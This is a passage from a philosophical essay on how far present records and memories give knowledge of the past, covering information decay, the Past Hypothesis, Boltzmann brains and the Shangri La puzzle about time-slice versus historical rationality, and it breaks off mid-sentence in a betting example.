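
Under these conditions, the mutual information between past and present decays exponentially to zero as the time between them grows. In the register, after enough copies, each further copy preserves about 92% of the remaining information. If a clerk wrote the *opposite* word every year without fail, the condition about cycles would not hold, and a reader who knew how many copies there had been could always recover the full bit. The condition about screening off applies to the whole state of the system and need not hold for what an agent observes at one moment.

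Suppose a distant cause D affects a nearer cause P, which affects an outcome E, and P screens off D from E. By the data processing inequality, the mutual information I(E; D) cannot be greater than either I(E; P) or I(P; D), even if the two steps are entirely different processes. For example, if a copy of a record loses some information, a later clerk working only from that copy cannot restore it.

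The inequality also connects the two senses of "present". If a past theft can affect Dana's mind tomorrow only through the state of the world today, her mind tomorrow cannot contain more information about the theft than the whole world contains today. The state of the world therefore limits how much any agent can find out about the past, and an agent will normally find out far less than that limit allows.

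### Why some old events are better known than recent ones

Sober and Steel apply these results to a population of fixed size in which, at each step, one individual reproduces and one dies. Each individual has trait A or trait B. If offspring can mutate, the population can move from any mixture to any other, so information about its ancestral mixture fades. Without mutation, the population eventually becomes all A or all B and stays that way. This end state carries information about the ancestors even after infinite time, because the population cannot leave it and the convergence theorem does not apply.

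How much a present trait reveals about the past depends on what caused it to spread. Suppose a population has 100 individuals and all of them now have trait A. If survival depended only on chance, a population that started with *i* individuals of type A had an *i*/100 probability of ending up this way. The present state is therefore 20 times as probable if the population started with 100 such individuals as if it started with 5. If natural selection affected the outcome, the ratio of the probabilities for starting numbers *i* and *j* is (1 − cⁱ)/(1 − cʲ), where *c* is below 1 if selection favoured A and above 1 if it worked against A. For the same starting numbers, the ratio is about 2.4 when *c* = 0.9 and above 22,000 when *c* = 1.1. A useful trait would probably have spread from almost any starting point, so its presence today is weak evidence of how common it used to be. Sober and Steel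 compare this with Darwin's view that fins are poor evidence of common descent for whales and fish, since animals that swim tend to evolve them anyway.

Selection can also preserve information. If it favours whichever trait is in the majority, small early differences become permanent, and the present holds more information about the past than it would after pure chance; if it favours the minority, the present holds less. Both results assume that the smaller of the two starting numbers is below half the population. Some processes destroy all information about the past in finite time. For example, a clerk who decided one year's entry by tossing a fair coin would immediately erase all information about the original debt.

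Keeping several separate series of copies can offset decay. Suppose three clerks each start a series from the original register. After ten copies, an entry in any one series is right with probability 0.83, but the majority of the three is right with probability 0.93. More series can make up for greater age, but the number needed rises steeply. After a hundred copies in each series, it would take about 15,000 series for the majority to be right 98 per cent of the time. For the same reason, biologists may know more about an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants than about a recent one with two. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because information about the ancient ancestor can reach descendants on other branches without passing through the recent one.

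Where the branches divide also matters. Three series that all descend from the clerk's tenth copy share any mistake in that copy, which can make them worse evidence than three series that separated at the start. Sober and Steel report that separate series are better evidence in two-state systems where both changes are equally probable. In systems with five or more states, however, a branching tree sometimes reveals more about the origin than the same number of independent lines.

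Fossils are also imperfect records of an ancestor. A fossil may come from an extinct relative rather than an ancestor, it usually preserves only the hard parts of the body, and it decays too. *Decoherent Histories Quantum Mechanics Starting with Records of What Happens* (2016) makes the more general point that realistic records never correlate exactly with the history they record.

These results support the earlier suggestion that an agent would find it hard to tamper consistently with every record of an event. If an event has many independent consequences, forging one record leaves the others intact. But a private theft of $100 in cash may leave only a memory and a gap in a drawer, and both can disappear within a few years.

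### Light from a star that exploded in 1572

In November 1572, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a bright new star that was actually a supernova, or exploding star. Astronomers classify supernovae by their spectra, the distribution of their light across wavelengths, which nobody could measure at the time. But some of the light that left in other directions struck clouds of interstellar dust and scattered towards Earth. It took a longer route and arrived more than four centuries after the light Tycho saw. Krause and colleagues reported the spectrum of this light echo in *Nature* in 2008 and identified the explosion as a typical Type Ia supernova, a kind that astronomers attribute to the destruction of a white dwarf, the dense remnant of an ordinary star.

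The light that reached the telescope in 2008 was still 108 light-years away in 1900. The information it carried was already part of the world's state, but no astronomer had it, and nobody on Earth could have obtained it by searching harder. The containment claim therefore has to mention what the future will bring. As with Dana's letter, at most the expectation that such light might one day arrive could have affected an astronomer's choices in 1900.

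Information decays along any single chain, but people still knew more about the explosion in 2008 than in 1900. The light echo had reached Earth by a separate path from the notebooks and memories of earlier astronomers. That path ran through nearly empty space, where light changes very little, so the echo was more like the population without mutation than the yearly copies of the register.

Most scattered light never comes back. Hartle gives the example of a dust grain a millimetre across in deep space, which scatters about 10¹¹ photons every second. Anyone who did not prepare in advance to collect those photons cannot catch them later, because they leave at the speed of light. The state of the whole world may therefore preserve details of the past that no agent will ever be able to learn. An argument that the laws of physics lose no information supports only the claim that the world keeps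 a complete record, not that anyone has access to it, now or later.

### A world that began five minutes ago

One can also doubt whether the traces came from the past at all. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell observed that the world could logically have come into being five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with a population that "remembered" an unreal past. *Remberances Mementos and Time Capsules* gives a version in which the world is three seconds old and includes fossils and history books as well as memories. It uses the example to illustrate a gap that was always there between records and what they are supposed to record.

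Further research cannot settle whether Russell's hypothesis that the world is five minutes old is true. It predicts every fossil, letter and memory that ordinary history predicts, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 for any observation. An agent that updates by conditionalization will therefore keep its initial relative credences in them. If Dana starts with a credence of one in a million in Russell's hypothesis, no discovery about the past will change it.

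Her starting credence can still affect what she does. In the restitution example, she returns the money only if her credence in the theft exceeds 2/3. Suppose that credence would be 0.9 if she took an ordinary past for granted. If her credence in Russell's hypothesis is one in a million, she still returns the money. If it is 0.3, her credence in the theft falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and she keeps the money. A sealed letter reporting a theft could raise her credence in the theft to at most 0.7, because the letter might also be five minutes old.

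Russell offered his hypothesis only as a possibility, and hardly anyone gives it a probability of 0.3. An argument from physics seems to give people reason to take a related hypothesis much more seriously.

### Why statistical mechanics alone makes records suspect

Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of large objects through the motions of their small parts. Physicists group exact arrangements that look alike on a large scale into one **macrostate**. The **entropy** of a macrostate increases with the number of arrangements in it, or more precisely with the logarithm of the volume they occupy in the space of all possible arrangements. Disordered macrostates contain vastly more arrangements than ordered ones, so a system that starts out ordered will almost certainly become more disordered. Chen (2020) explains in *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* that this reasoning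 applies equally in both directions of time, because the basic laws of motion do not distinguish past from future.

Suppose a machine picks one of 100 coins on a tray at random every second and turns it over. Once the machine has run undisturbed for a very long time, the tray usually shows about 50 heads, but suppose it now shows 80. The next coin picked will be a head with probability 0.8, so there will probably be 79 heads a second from now. Because the machine has run undisturbed for so long, Bayes' theorem gives the same probability, 0.8, that there were 79 heads a second ago. The 80 heads are therefore probably a chance peak, with fewer heads both before and after.

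A tray of 100 coins has about 5 × 10²⁰ arrangements with 80 heads and only one with 100. On these statistics alone, a tray that now shows 80 heads is far more likely to have reached that state directly by chance than to have started by chance with 100 heads and become more disordered since, though an observer might prefer the second explanation.

Fossils, books and memories are ordered arrangements. Given only statistical mechanics and the present state of the world, the most probable explanation would be that they formed by chance out of a more disordered past, in which case they would not be records of anything.

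The **Past Hypothesis**, the assumption that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy, blocks this conclusion. The idea is Ludwig Boltzmann's, and the philosopher David Albert named it. A further assumption, the Statistical Postulate, spreads probability evenly over the exact arrangements within that macrostate. In the coin example, adding the Past Hypothesis is like learning that someone set all 100 coins to heads 24 seconds ago. After 24 turns, the average number of heads is about 81, so 80 is unsurprising and the tray was more ordered earlier.

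The Past Hypothesis allows the world to contain reliable records. Hartle explains that many records form through irreversible processes in which entropy rises, such as a meteorite's impact on the moon or the drying of ink on a page. A crater is therefore a record of a past impact, not a future one. His definition of a record also covers present features that correlate with later events, such as a table of future eclipses, but these are rarer because only fairly predictable processes provide them. *Are mental states nonlocal?* (2020) points out that without the Past Hypothesis, nobody would know whether to interpret a present pattern as a memory, a sign of something to come or an accident.

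The Past Hypothesis is controversial. Some critics Chen cites object that the entropy of the early universe is not well defined, and others that the hypothesis is ad hoc. Chen replies that it does everything a fundamental law does and should count as a candidate for one. More important for the containment claim, the hypothesis is an assumption that people use to interpret the records they have, not a further record.

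According to Hartle, the present quantum state is enough to calculate the probabilities of future events, but the probabilities of past events also require a theory of the universe's initial state. Running the equations backwards from the present generally gives the wrong answer. This makes no practical difference for some large objects, such as planets, because their motion follows classical laws closely enough.

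### An argument that undermines its own evidence

If ordered things can form by chance, small ones will do so much more often than large ones. A single brain with all of Dana's memories would form far more often than a whole planet with Dana on it. Physicists call such a brain a **Boltzmann brain**. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, set out the usual case for thinking that you are one. It assumes only the known laws of motion and present data, and gives equal probability to every history compatible with both. The reasoning about entropy then implies that the data are most probably a chance fluctuation. If the universe also settles into a very long-lasting equilibrium, fluctuations will reproduce the same data repeatedly, which appears to strengthen the conclusion.

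Rovelli and Wolpert accept that the conclusion follows from these premises but object to how the argument combines them. Laws of motion relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another, so nobody could discover them from data about a single moment. Physicists learned them from records of past experiments. Using the laws therefore requires assuming that those records are reliable, which contradicts the conclusion that they are accidents. Without that assumption, there is no reason to believe the laws on which the argument for Boltzmann brains depends.

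They compare the argument for Boltzmann brains to a criminal case based on half the evidence. One security video, along with fingerprints on a gun, suggests that Bob killed John out of jealousy. A second video shows a robber taking Bob's gun and shooting John while the two friends were talking calmly. A jury that saw only the first video would convict Bob, and its reasoning might be faultless. Similarly, the argument keeps the laws of physics but discards the evidence that people used to discover them.

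One possible reply is that the laws are true whether or not anyone has evidence for them, so the argument can start from the laws themselves. Rovelli and Wolpert answer that the dispute is about how probable someone should think it is that they are a Boltzmann brain, which can depend only on what they have reason to rely on. This answer is convincing against someone who tries to use physics to argue for Boltzmann brains. Rovelli and Wolpert acknowledge that it does not prove that no such brains exist, and that variants of the hypothesis are self-consistent.

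The answer also doesn't address Russell's hypothesis, which never depended on physics. Rovelli and Wolpert compare such doubts to the thought that one might be a butterfly dreaming of being a person. No data could confirm or refute them, and science ignores them unless something makes them plausible. Rovelli and Wolpert admit that the ordinary view is circular as well, since people trust the second law of thermodynamics (that entropy tends to increase) because of their records and trust their records because of the second law. They consider this circle harmless as long as the resulting picture of the world is coherent and makes successful predictions.

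This is a reasonable defence of ordinary practice, but it will not persuade someone who doubts all records. By the time a person sees a prediction come true, they have only a memory of making it, so if memories are in doubt, it is also in doubt whether the prediction succeeded.

### Whether the past is more than its records

Page (1993) argues in *Clock Time and Entropy* that physicists can test only claims about the present. Suppose a theory gives the probability that an electron's spin points up now if it pointed up a minute ago. A physicist cannot compare the two moments directly, only the electron's spin now with a present record of its earlier spin. Page therefore argues that the testable probabilities are those that relate one present fact to another. He also quotes the physicist John Wheeler's more extreme statement that the past exists only as present records. The claim that knowledge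 of the past lies wholly in the present and future requires only Page's view about testing. The fact that people learn about the past through records does not imply that the past consists of records.

Hartle agrees with Page that people reconstruct the past from present records, but he rejects the idea that physics can do without the past. Many texts give 55 BC as the date of the first Roman invasion of Britain. One could in principle use the physical details of all these texts to predict that the next one found will give the same date. It is much easier to infer that Caesar invaded in 55 BC and predict the date from that. The invasion explains why the texts agree, while most details of their paper, typeface and location are irrelevant to the prediction. Hartle's point resembles the earlier one about Dana's utility function, where a description that included history was simpler than an equivalent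 one without it.

In *The Quantum Mechanics of Cosmology* (2018), lectures he gave in 1989, Hartle adds that correlations among present records describe history only if a theory also connects those records with past events. Physicists need the same connection to estimate how often records are wrong. Nobody could say that an entry in the register has a 0.02 chance of being mistaken without some idea of what it is supposed to match. The opposite view treats all memories and records as mere statements about the present, and *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* calls it a "solipsism of the moment". Someone who holds this view will accept any theory that fits their present experience.

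Some physicists have nevertheless tried to do without a past. Gomes (2018), in *Timeless configuration space and the emergence of classical behavior*, proposes a theory in which all possible arrangements of the universe exist and time is not fundamental. In this theory, what people call history is a pattern of agreement among the records within an arrangement, as if they had all developed from an earlier arrangement. Gomes replaces the Past Hypothesis with the assumption that one particular arrangement has a special status, so even this theory requires something beyond the records to explain why they agree.

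John Bell, a physicist who worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics, saw such views as a warning. In a 1981 paper that Butterfield quotes at length in *The End of Time?*, Bell wrote that "we have no access to the past", only to memories and records, which are themselves present phenomena. The sceptic on LessWrong wrote almost exactly the same thing, but Bell was describing a consequence of one reading of Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which nothing connects the world's state at one time with a particular state at another. He called the result a radical solipsism that replaces the past with memories, much as ordinary solipsism replaces the outside world with impressions. He compared it to the idea that God created the world in 4004 BC, complete with tree rings for years that never happened.

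In *Philosophical lessons of entanglement* (2011), Sudbery, who is more sympathetic to Everett, hopes that physicists can show how a present state comes to contain a consistent record of a sequence of earlier ones. But he accepts that this would not fully answer Bell, because a state of memory is still a present state. An account of how memories form can explain why they agree with each other and with the theory, but it cannot establish that the remembered events happened.

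Butterfield questions the premise that people are locked in the present. Even simple mental states take time, and it is doubtful that anyone could feel deep grief for only a second. If so, nobody can fully describe a person's evidence as a set of records at a single instant. The containment claim is compatible with this objection if "present" means a short interval rather than an instant. What Dana knows about last year would still have to reach her through that interval. The objection is more serious for anyone who claims that only an instant exists, because they must explain why experience seems to last.

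### Missing traces and false traces

A record can fail because it has lost information or because it never had any connection with the past, and either failure can occur without the other. The hundredth copy of the register contains almost no information about the original debt, but it need not mislead a reader who knows how often the clerk makes mistakes, because that reader will consider the two possibilities almost equally likely. If the laws of Russell's world are one-to-one, calculating backwards from its present state would produce a complete history, but nothing in that history from before the last five minutes would have happened.

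The remedies are different too. If Dana's memory of the theft has faded, she can look for a letter, a witness or a mark on the drawer, and several independent traces may together restore a high credence. If she doubts all traces equally, finding more of them will not help. If she suspects only that someone planted a particular memory, she can check it against records that person could not have reached.

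The containment claim still holds under both kinds of failure. Dana cannot know what the traces have lost, and her assumptions about which traces to trust are part of her present state, just as her memories are. But those assumptions are not traces of anything. Two people with the same memories and the same letters could trust them to different degrees, and one might return the $100 while the other kept it.

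## Shangri La and memories that may have been planted

Dana's credence in the theft decides whether she returns the $100, and her present state produces that credence. The dependence claim covers only this, not whether her credence is the one she ought to have. On the **time-slice view**, what it is rational to believe now depends only on the agent's present mental state. On the **historical view**, it can also depend on how the agent came to be in that state. The two views usually agree because people tend to retain their evidence, so philosophers test them on cases where someone had good evidence and may since have lost it.

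### A coin, two roads and one memory

The best-known case comes from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. By law, travellers may enter Shangri La only if, once inside, they no longer know which road they took. The guardians toss a fair coin to choose the traveller's road. On heads, he goes by the Mountains and keeps his memories. On tails, he goes by the Sea, and at the gate the guardians replace his memories of the voyage with memories of the Mountains. The traveller knows all this from the start.

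Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, calls the traveller Hugh. Before the coin toss, Hugh's credence that he will go by the Mountains is 1/2. Suppose the coin lands heads. On the road he sees the peaks, and his credence rises to 1. He then walks through the gate, and nobody alters his memories. Arntzenius argues that his credence should still fall back to 1/2. Hugh knows he would have these memories whichever road he took, so the only relevant information he has left is that the coin was fair.

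This fall from 1 to 1/2 violates conditionalization. With P₀ for an agent's credences before learning E and P₁ for those afterwards, the rule is

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) = P₀(H and E) / P₀(E)

Conditionalization gives credence 0 to every possibility that conflicts with E and keeps the proportions among the others. A credence of 0 can never rise again, so a credence of 1 stays at 1. Hugh learns nothing at the gate that counts against the Mountains, so the rule requires him to stay certain. If his credence on the road is 0.999 instead of 1, it is still 0.999 in the city.

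Both sides agree that the memory gives no evidence about which road the traveller took. A traveller in the city has the memory with probability 1 on either road, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the memory does not change any credence. The two sides disagree about which credence the traveller should start from, the 1/2 from before the toss or the certainty from the road.

### The case for judging beliefs by the present alone

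Ordinary forgetting raises the same problem. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives the example of someone who is certain today that she had cereal for breakfast. In ten years she will have forgotten, without having learned anything new about that breakfast. Conditionalization requires her to remain certain anyway, which Hedden finds absurd.

One of Hedden's two arguments starts from internalism, the view that being rational means believing sensibly given one's own perspective. Internalists hold that facts about the outside world, such as whether a person's eyes are reliable, affect what she ought to believe only by affecting her mind. Hedden argues that her past mental states likewise matter only through their effects on her present ones, which make up her perspective. One might object that really remembering the Mountains is a different mental state from merely seeming to, so Mountain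 and Sea travellers still differ inside the city. Hedden replies that once Hugh enters the city, he no longer knows which road he took. Had the coin landed the other way, he could have held the same belief and been wrong.

Hedden's other argument, which he puts first and considers sufficient by itself, concerns personal identity. A machine scans a woman called Pre in New York, vaporises her body and builds two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as one of them, as both or as neither. Conditionalization ties Lefty's credences to Pre's only if Lefty *is* Pre. But Lefty's present evidence is enough to determine what she should believe about the weather outside her window, whether or not she is Pre.

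Hedden's replacement rule sets an agent's credences at each moment equal to a fixed starting probability P, conditional on all the evidence the agent has at that moment:

credence now in H = P(H | present evidence)

Meacham surveys rules of this form in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* and calls the starting function an ur-prior. In Hugh's case, P gives the Mountains a probability of 1/2. On the road, his evidence includes the sight of the peaks, which raises his credence to 1. In the city, his evidence includes only an apparent memory he would have had either way, so the rule returns 1/2. The rule needs no separate provision for forgetting. It also agrees with conditionalization as long as evidence only accumulates, because conditioning P on two pieces of evidence together gives the same result as conditioning on one and then the other.

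The replacement rule also corrects mistakes. Suppose Dana missed the significance of the pay envelope and kept her credence that she earned the money at 0.7, when she should have raised it to about 0.95, or odds of 21 to 1. A neighbour then makes a remark that is three times as probable if she did not earn the money as if she did. If she conditionalizes on the remark from 0.7, her credence falls to 0.44. Under the replacement rule, she goes back to the original 0.7 and uses both clues, which gives odds of 21 to 3, or a credence of 0.875.

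One source Meacham considers for the starting function is the agent's own initial credences. The rule would then make present rationality depend on a fact about the distant past, so a defender of the time-slice view needs another source. Hedden appeals to what he calls Uniqueness, the principle that there is exactly one rational state of belief for any body of evidence. Two people who have the same memories and letters but trust them to different degrees therefore cannot both be fully rational. Hedden can also use Uniqueness, rather than a rule about how beliefs should change, to criticise a physicist who switches between theories all day without new evidence. But nobody has written down the uniquely rational function. Hedden accepts that determining it takes substantive standards, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, as well as formal principles.

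### Forgotten evidence and remembered facts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman raised the problem of forgotten evidence as an objection to internalism. Suppose a renowned biologist tells Ann that frogs have three livers, while Ben gets the same idea from a joke. Years later, both have forgotten the source, hold the belief equally firmly and are alike in every other relevant way. If Ann's belief is rational and Ben's is not, only their pasts can explain the difference.

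*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025), which uses the biologist example, describes the reply that the belief may itself be present evidence. Someone who usually forms beliefs about animals on good grounds can take having such a belief as a sign that she once had good grounds for it. On this account, Ann and Ben are equally rational now, and Ben's mistake was to trust the joke in the first place.

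David James Barnett, another philosopher, is suspicious of this. He argues that if someone forms a belief for bad reasons on Tuesday and still holds it on Wednesday, it would be strange for a night's sleep to have made it rational. Weatherson answers that the person in Barnett's example has forgotten nothing, so her bad reasons are still part of her present evidence and can still discredit the belief. This answer does not cover Ben, who has forgotten his reasons, but it is also less clear that he is doing anything wrong now. Few people can say where they learned most of what they know, and it would be harsh to require them to. Intuitions about such pairs are too uncertain to decide between the two views.

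Weatherson's own argument for the historical view is about what memory provides. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005, though he does not remember learning it. On one theory, his evidence is that he seems to remember the win, and he also needs a reason to trust his memory. Weatherson objects that checking memory's track record would require relying on memory. On a second theory, the apparent memory is enough unless there is a reason to doubt it. This avoids the circle, but it oddly implies that a mathematician who uses a theorem she proved last year is reasoning from a contingent fact about her own mind. Weatherson prefers a third theory, on which the White Sox's win became part of his evidence in 2005 and memory has preserved it since, without needing to supply new evidence for it.

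He defends this theory with a more elaborate Shangri La. Travellers must first choose between two yeast spreads, Vegemite and Marmite. Sati has always preferred Vegemite, chooses it and goes by the Mountains without a coin toss. The priests dislike Marmite eaters and toss a coin to decide each one's route. If the coin sends a Marmite eater by the Sea, they replace his memories with false ones, in which he has always preferred Vegemite, chose it at the gate and went by the Mountains. This happens to Joe. In the city, Joe and Sati seem to remember the same things. Weatherson thinks Sati knows she came by the Mountains, but Joe should not be very confident that he did. On the time-slice view, they have the same evidence and so should believe the same thing about their routes.

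Weatherson does not extend this verdict to Hugh. A remembered fact stays part of a person's evidence only until she forgets it or gets good reason to distrust her memory. Hugh has such a reason, because he was one coin toss away from a false memory. Sati would have needed a different upbringing as well as an unlucky toss to end up with one. The historical view is therefore compatible with Arntzenius's answer, and Hugh's case alone does not refute either view.

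The verdict about Sati depends on how common people like Joe are. Weatherson says that she should not decide what her evidence is by first calculating the probability that someone has wiped her memory, because that probability depends on her evidence. This is convincing if wiping is rare. But if Sati knew that half the people in the city who remember choosing Vegemite really chose Marmite, her confidence would look much less secure, even though her own past would be the same. That gives a defender of the time-slice view some reason to reject the intuition the argument relies on.

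### Standards for changes of mind

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts Hedden's internalist premise but denies that his conclusion follows. He compares the argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because it occupies a single place at each instant, but motion happens over a period. Podgorski argues that reasoning does too. Even if present mental states settle which beliefs are rational at each moment, there is a further question about whether the person reasoned well in getting from one to the next.

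In one of Podgorski's examples, his friend Minnie promises to come to his party. She normally enjoys breaking promises, but she superstitiously keeps any she makes on the thirteenth of the month, and today is the thirteenth. He starts forming the belief that she will come, and forgets the date just as he finishes. His evidence at that moment suggests that she will stay away, but to form that belief he would have had to ignore good evidence while he was thinking. Podgorski concludes that the evidence that justifies forming a belief comes before the belief. He also allows that he may have to give the belief up once he has forgotten the date. The example therefore supports standards for reasoning, but it doesn't show that Hugh should stay certain in the city.

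His approach also answers the argument from duplication. Standards for reasoning apply wherever one mental state causes another in the right way, and Pre's thoughts cause Lefty's in this way whether or not the two are the same person. The causal condition matters because credences can change in the right pattern by accident. If lightning strikes happened to rearrange someone's brain so that her credences changed exactly as conditionalization requires, she would satisfy the rule without having reasoned.

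Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, objects that the time-slice view permits people to discard evidence. In her example, a man with firm opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime reads a study that contradicts him, involuntarily loses all trace of it and stays as confident as before. His beliefs may fit the evidence he has at every moment, so on the time-slice view he has done nothing irrational, though most people would call this a textbook case of bias. Carr also imagines an agent whose beliefs all change at random every minute, so that she says she comes from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. On the time-slice view, she is ideally rational if each set of beliefs is coherent and fits her experience at the time.

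Hedden accepts a similar consequence. He thinks that if a demon kept changing someone's experiences and erasing her memory of the changes, her beliefs should change too, which would be unfortunate but not irrational. This is reasonable to say about a victim, but harder to say about the man in Carr's first example, whose own bias erases his memories.

Carr and Podgorski both ask what counts as present evidence. If it is what a person believes or knows, then wild changes of belief also change the evidence, and Uniqueness gives no reason to criticise them. If it is only present experience, it is too little to support most of what anybody knows. *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, an earlier talk by Schwarz, uses two robots that collect tennis balls to illustrate the difficulty. One keeps the position of each ball and basket in memory until it detects something to the contrary. The other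 erases its memory at every instant and refills it from its sensors, so it loses track of a basket as soon as it turns away. The first robot does the job much better, and the talk concludes that earlier evidence can support a present belief.

A commenter asked why the information in the first robot's memory isn't present evidence. A defender of the time-slice view should probably answer that it is. But then Hugh's stored belief that he went by the Mountains is present evidence too. The argument for 1/2 then has to be that he would have had the same stored belief if he had gone by the Sea, rather than that the fairness of the coin is his only relevant evidence. Whether he would have had that belief depends on what the guardians alter.

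### Evidence that deteriorates while belief need not

Schwarz's 2025 paper covers cases in which nobody tampers with the agent's memory. A scientist decides to build a living duplicate of her own brain in a vat. On Monday she is confident that she is not a brain in a vat. On Friday she switches the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as she does. The time-slice verdict is that on Friday her credence that she is an ordinary person should fall to about 1/2. Schwarz derives this from three assumptions. First, her evidence makes it highly probable that she is one of exactly two subjects, an ordinary person and a brain in a vat. Second, if her evidence is compatible with being one of two internally identical subjects in the same world, it is compatible with being the other. Third, if it is compatible with both, it supports both equally.

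Schwarz thinks she should stay confident, and he has four arguments.

- **Conservatism:** On Monday she could have predicted everything she would learn by Friday, and none of it seemed to her to bear on whether she was an ordinary person. News that she fully expected should not change her mind.
- **Accuracy:** If she comes to doubt whether she is the scientist, she must also doubt that she had a childhood and went to school. She can foresee on Monday that this policy will take her further from the truth.
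- **Betting:** Someone can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that together are certain to lose her money.
- **Manipulation:** The policy would let people talk themselves into comfortable beliefs. Someone who finds a lump in her neck could arrange for 100 duplicates of herself, each with a harmless cyst. Her evidence would then give a probability of at least 100/101 that her own lump is harmless, though nothing has changed in her neck.

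The manipulation argument is the most persuasive of the four, because it does not depend on valuing old beliefs for their own sake. The obvious reply is that the patient has lost information about which of the 101 people she is, and losing information often has bad effects. Schwarz answers that she need not lose it, since she can keep the belief she had. But each duplicate seems to remember having had that belief too, and would be wrong to rely on it. Schwarz's principle applies only to someone whose present state developed out of the earlier one in the right way, so his answer requires that the duplicates not count as continuations of the original person, which he admits is not obvious.

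Someone who thinks belief should follow evidence could agree that the scientist should stay confident, because her memories of school are genuine and the duplicate's are not. Schwarz tests this idea with three chests, one of which holds a treasure. An agent gives each chest a credence of 1/3. She looks into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If she finds the treasure in either, that night someone puts her into the state she would have been in had the chest been empty, so on Wednesday she always seems to remember two empty chests.

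| Location of the treasure | Her genuine memories | Credence in blue, if only these count |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Green was empty | 1/2 |
| Green | Red was empty | 1/2 |
| Blue | Red and green were empty | About 1 |

Wherever the treasure is, her credence that it is in the blue chest rises from 1/3, reaching 2/3 on average. She could predict this on Sunday, so the rule is defective. Weatherson's version of the historical view seems to avoid this problem, because an agent who knows about the plan has reason to distrust both memories. Schwarz thinks she should end with a credence of 1/3 for each chest, as if she had learned nothing.

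To show that lost memories are not essential, Schwarz adds a case about waking up. A coin lands heads with probability 0.99. On heads, the experimenter puts the agent in one of 100 identical rooms and fills the other 99 with copies of her friend Pedro. On tails, there is one Pedro and 99 copies of her. She wakes and can tell that she is not a Pedro. If every room is equally probable, that observation has probability 0.01 on heads and 0.99 on tails, so

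P(heads | not Pedro) = (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

Schwarz thinks she should stay at 0.99, because she has forgotten nothing and was bound to find that she was not Pedro. He reaches this answer by following one person's beliefs through the night, whereas the calculation is based on the number of people in rooms. The case separates the two views, but it depends on disputed assumptions about how to reason when one has copies, so it is a weak guide to Hugh's situation, since he has no copies.

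Hedden asks why Hugh in the city should defer to credences he can no longer consult. Schwarz replies that this misunderstands conditionalization, which describes how the earlier state should develop into the later one and does not require the later Hugh to look up an old opinion and adopt it. That development can go well or badly whether or not anyone looks back on it. He adds that a creature made of one-second slices of different rational people, joined in random order, would not be recognisable as an agent. This is a strong objection to having no standards for change, but it does not establish that the right standard is to keep every certainty.

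### Who chooses the rule, and when

In the 2022 post *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz asks how a traveller should plan to change his beliefs at the gate if he wants them to be as accurate as possible. The answer depends on what the gate does to him. In the first case, the gate changes only the images in his memory, and he can otherwise choose any rule for revising his beliefs. If he takes the Mountain road, he should plan to stay confident that he came by the Mountains. If he takes the Sea road, he should plan to ignore the mountain memories he knows he will have and stay confident that he came by the Sea. Either way, he ends up with a true belief about his route and doesn't need to lower his confidence to 1/2.

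This cannot be what the guardians intend, because both travellers would still know their road and the law would bar them. Suppose instead that the gate makes a traveller's beliefs about his journey independent of what he believed before. He must then arrive with the same credence whichever road he took. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A credence of 1/2 always has an inaccuracy of 0.25, while a credence of 1 has an inaccuracy of 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false.

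| Credence in the Mountains on arrival | Expected penalty, judged before the toss | Expected penalty, judged on the Mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A traveller who chooses the rule before the toss should choose 1/2, but one who can still choose on the Mountain road should choose certainty, because he already knows which way the coin fell. A traveller who chooses 1/2 at the start can foresee that he will regret it as soon as he sees the peaks. Neither choice is a mistake, since the second uses information that was not available for the first.

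According to Schwarz, a traveller who fixes his credence in the Mountains at 1 while on the Mountain road arrives with knowledge but no evidence. His belief is true and he formed it on excellent grounds, but nothing in his present state supports the Mountains over the Sea. If Schwarz is right, knowledge of the past can carry over from the past without a present record to support it. This is compatible with the containment claim, because the knowledge is part of the traveller's present state.

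In the last variations, the traveller is a robot, and the gate will wipe its memory of the road. The robot's designers do not know how the coin will land. For a robot that goes by the Mountains, a design that makes it certain of the Mountains is in one sense best, but a design that simply made the robot believe every truth would have little to do with rationality. Schwarz proposes judging designs from a starting point that includes no contingent information. By that standard, the robot should end up with a credence of 1/2 that it came by the Mountains. He concludes that an ideal agent would still know which road it took, but a merely rational one would not. In his earlier talk, he had argued only that staying certain is not irrational.

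So if the gate wipes beliefs as well as images, Hedden and Schwarz, in his later work, recommend the same credence for different reasons. Hedden derives it from Hugh's evidence in the city, while Schwarz derives it from the best general policy for an agent that will lose information, which game theorists call imperfect recall.

### A ticket bought on the road and sold in the city

Hugh's case illustrates the betting argument. On the Mountain road, certain of where he is, he pays a bookmaker 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if he went by the Mountains. In the city his credence is 1/2, so he values the ticket at 0.50 and sells it back at that price, losing 0.40. Had he kept the ticket, he would have gained 0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Schwarz's example with the scientist works the same way. She pays 0.90 for a ticket that pays 1 if she ever went to school,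 sells it for 0.60 and loses 0.30.

The ticket complicates the story, because it is a record. Only someone who had seen the Mountains would have paid 0.90 for it, so finding it in his pocket would tell Hugh which road he took. To keep him at 1/2, the guardians must also give every Sea traveller a worthless forgery and a false memory of buying it. Now suppose the bookmaker does not know who took which road and offers 0.50 to everyone with a ticket. She gains 0.40 from each Mountain traveller and loses 0.50 on each forgery. Her average result is

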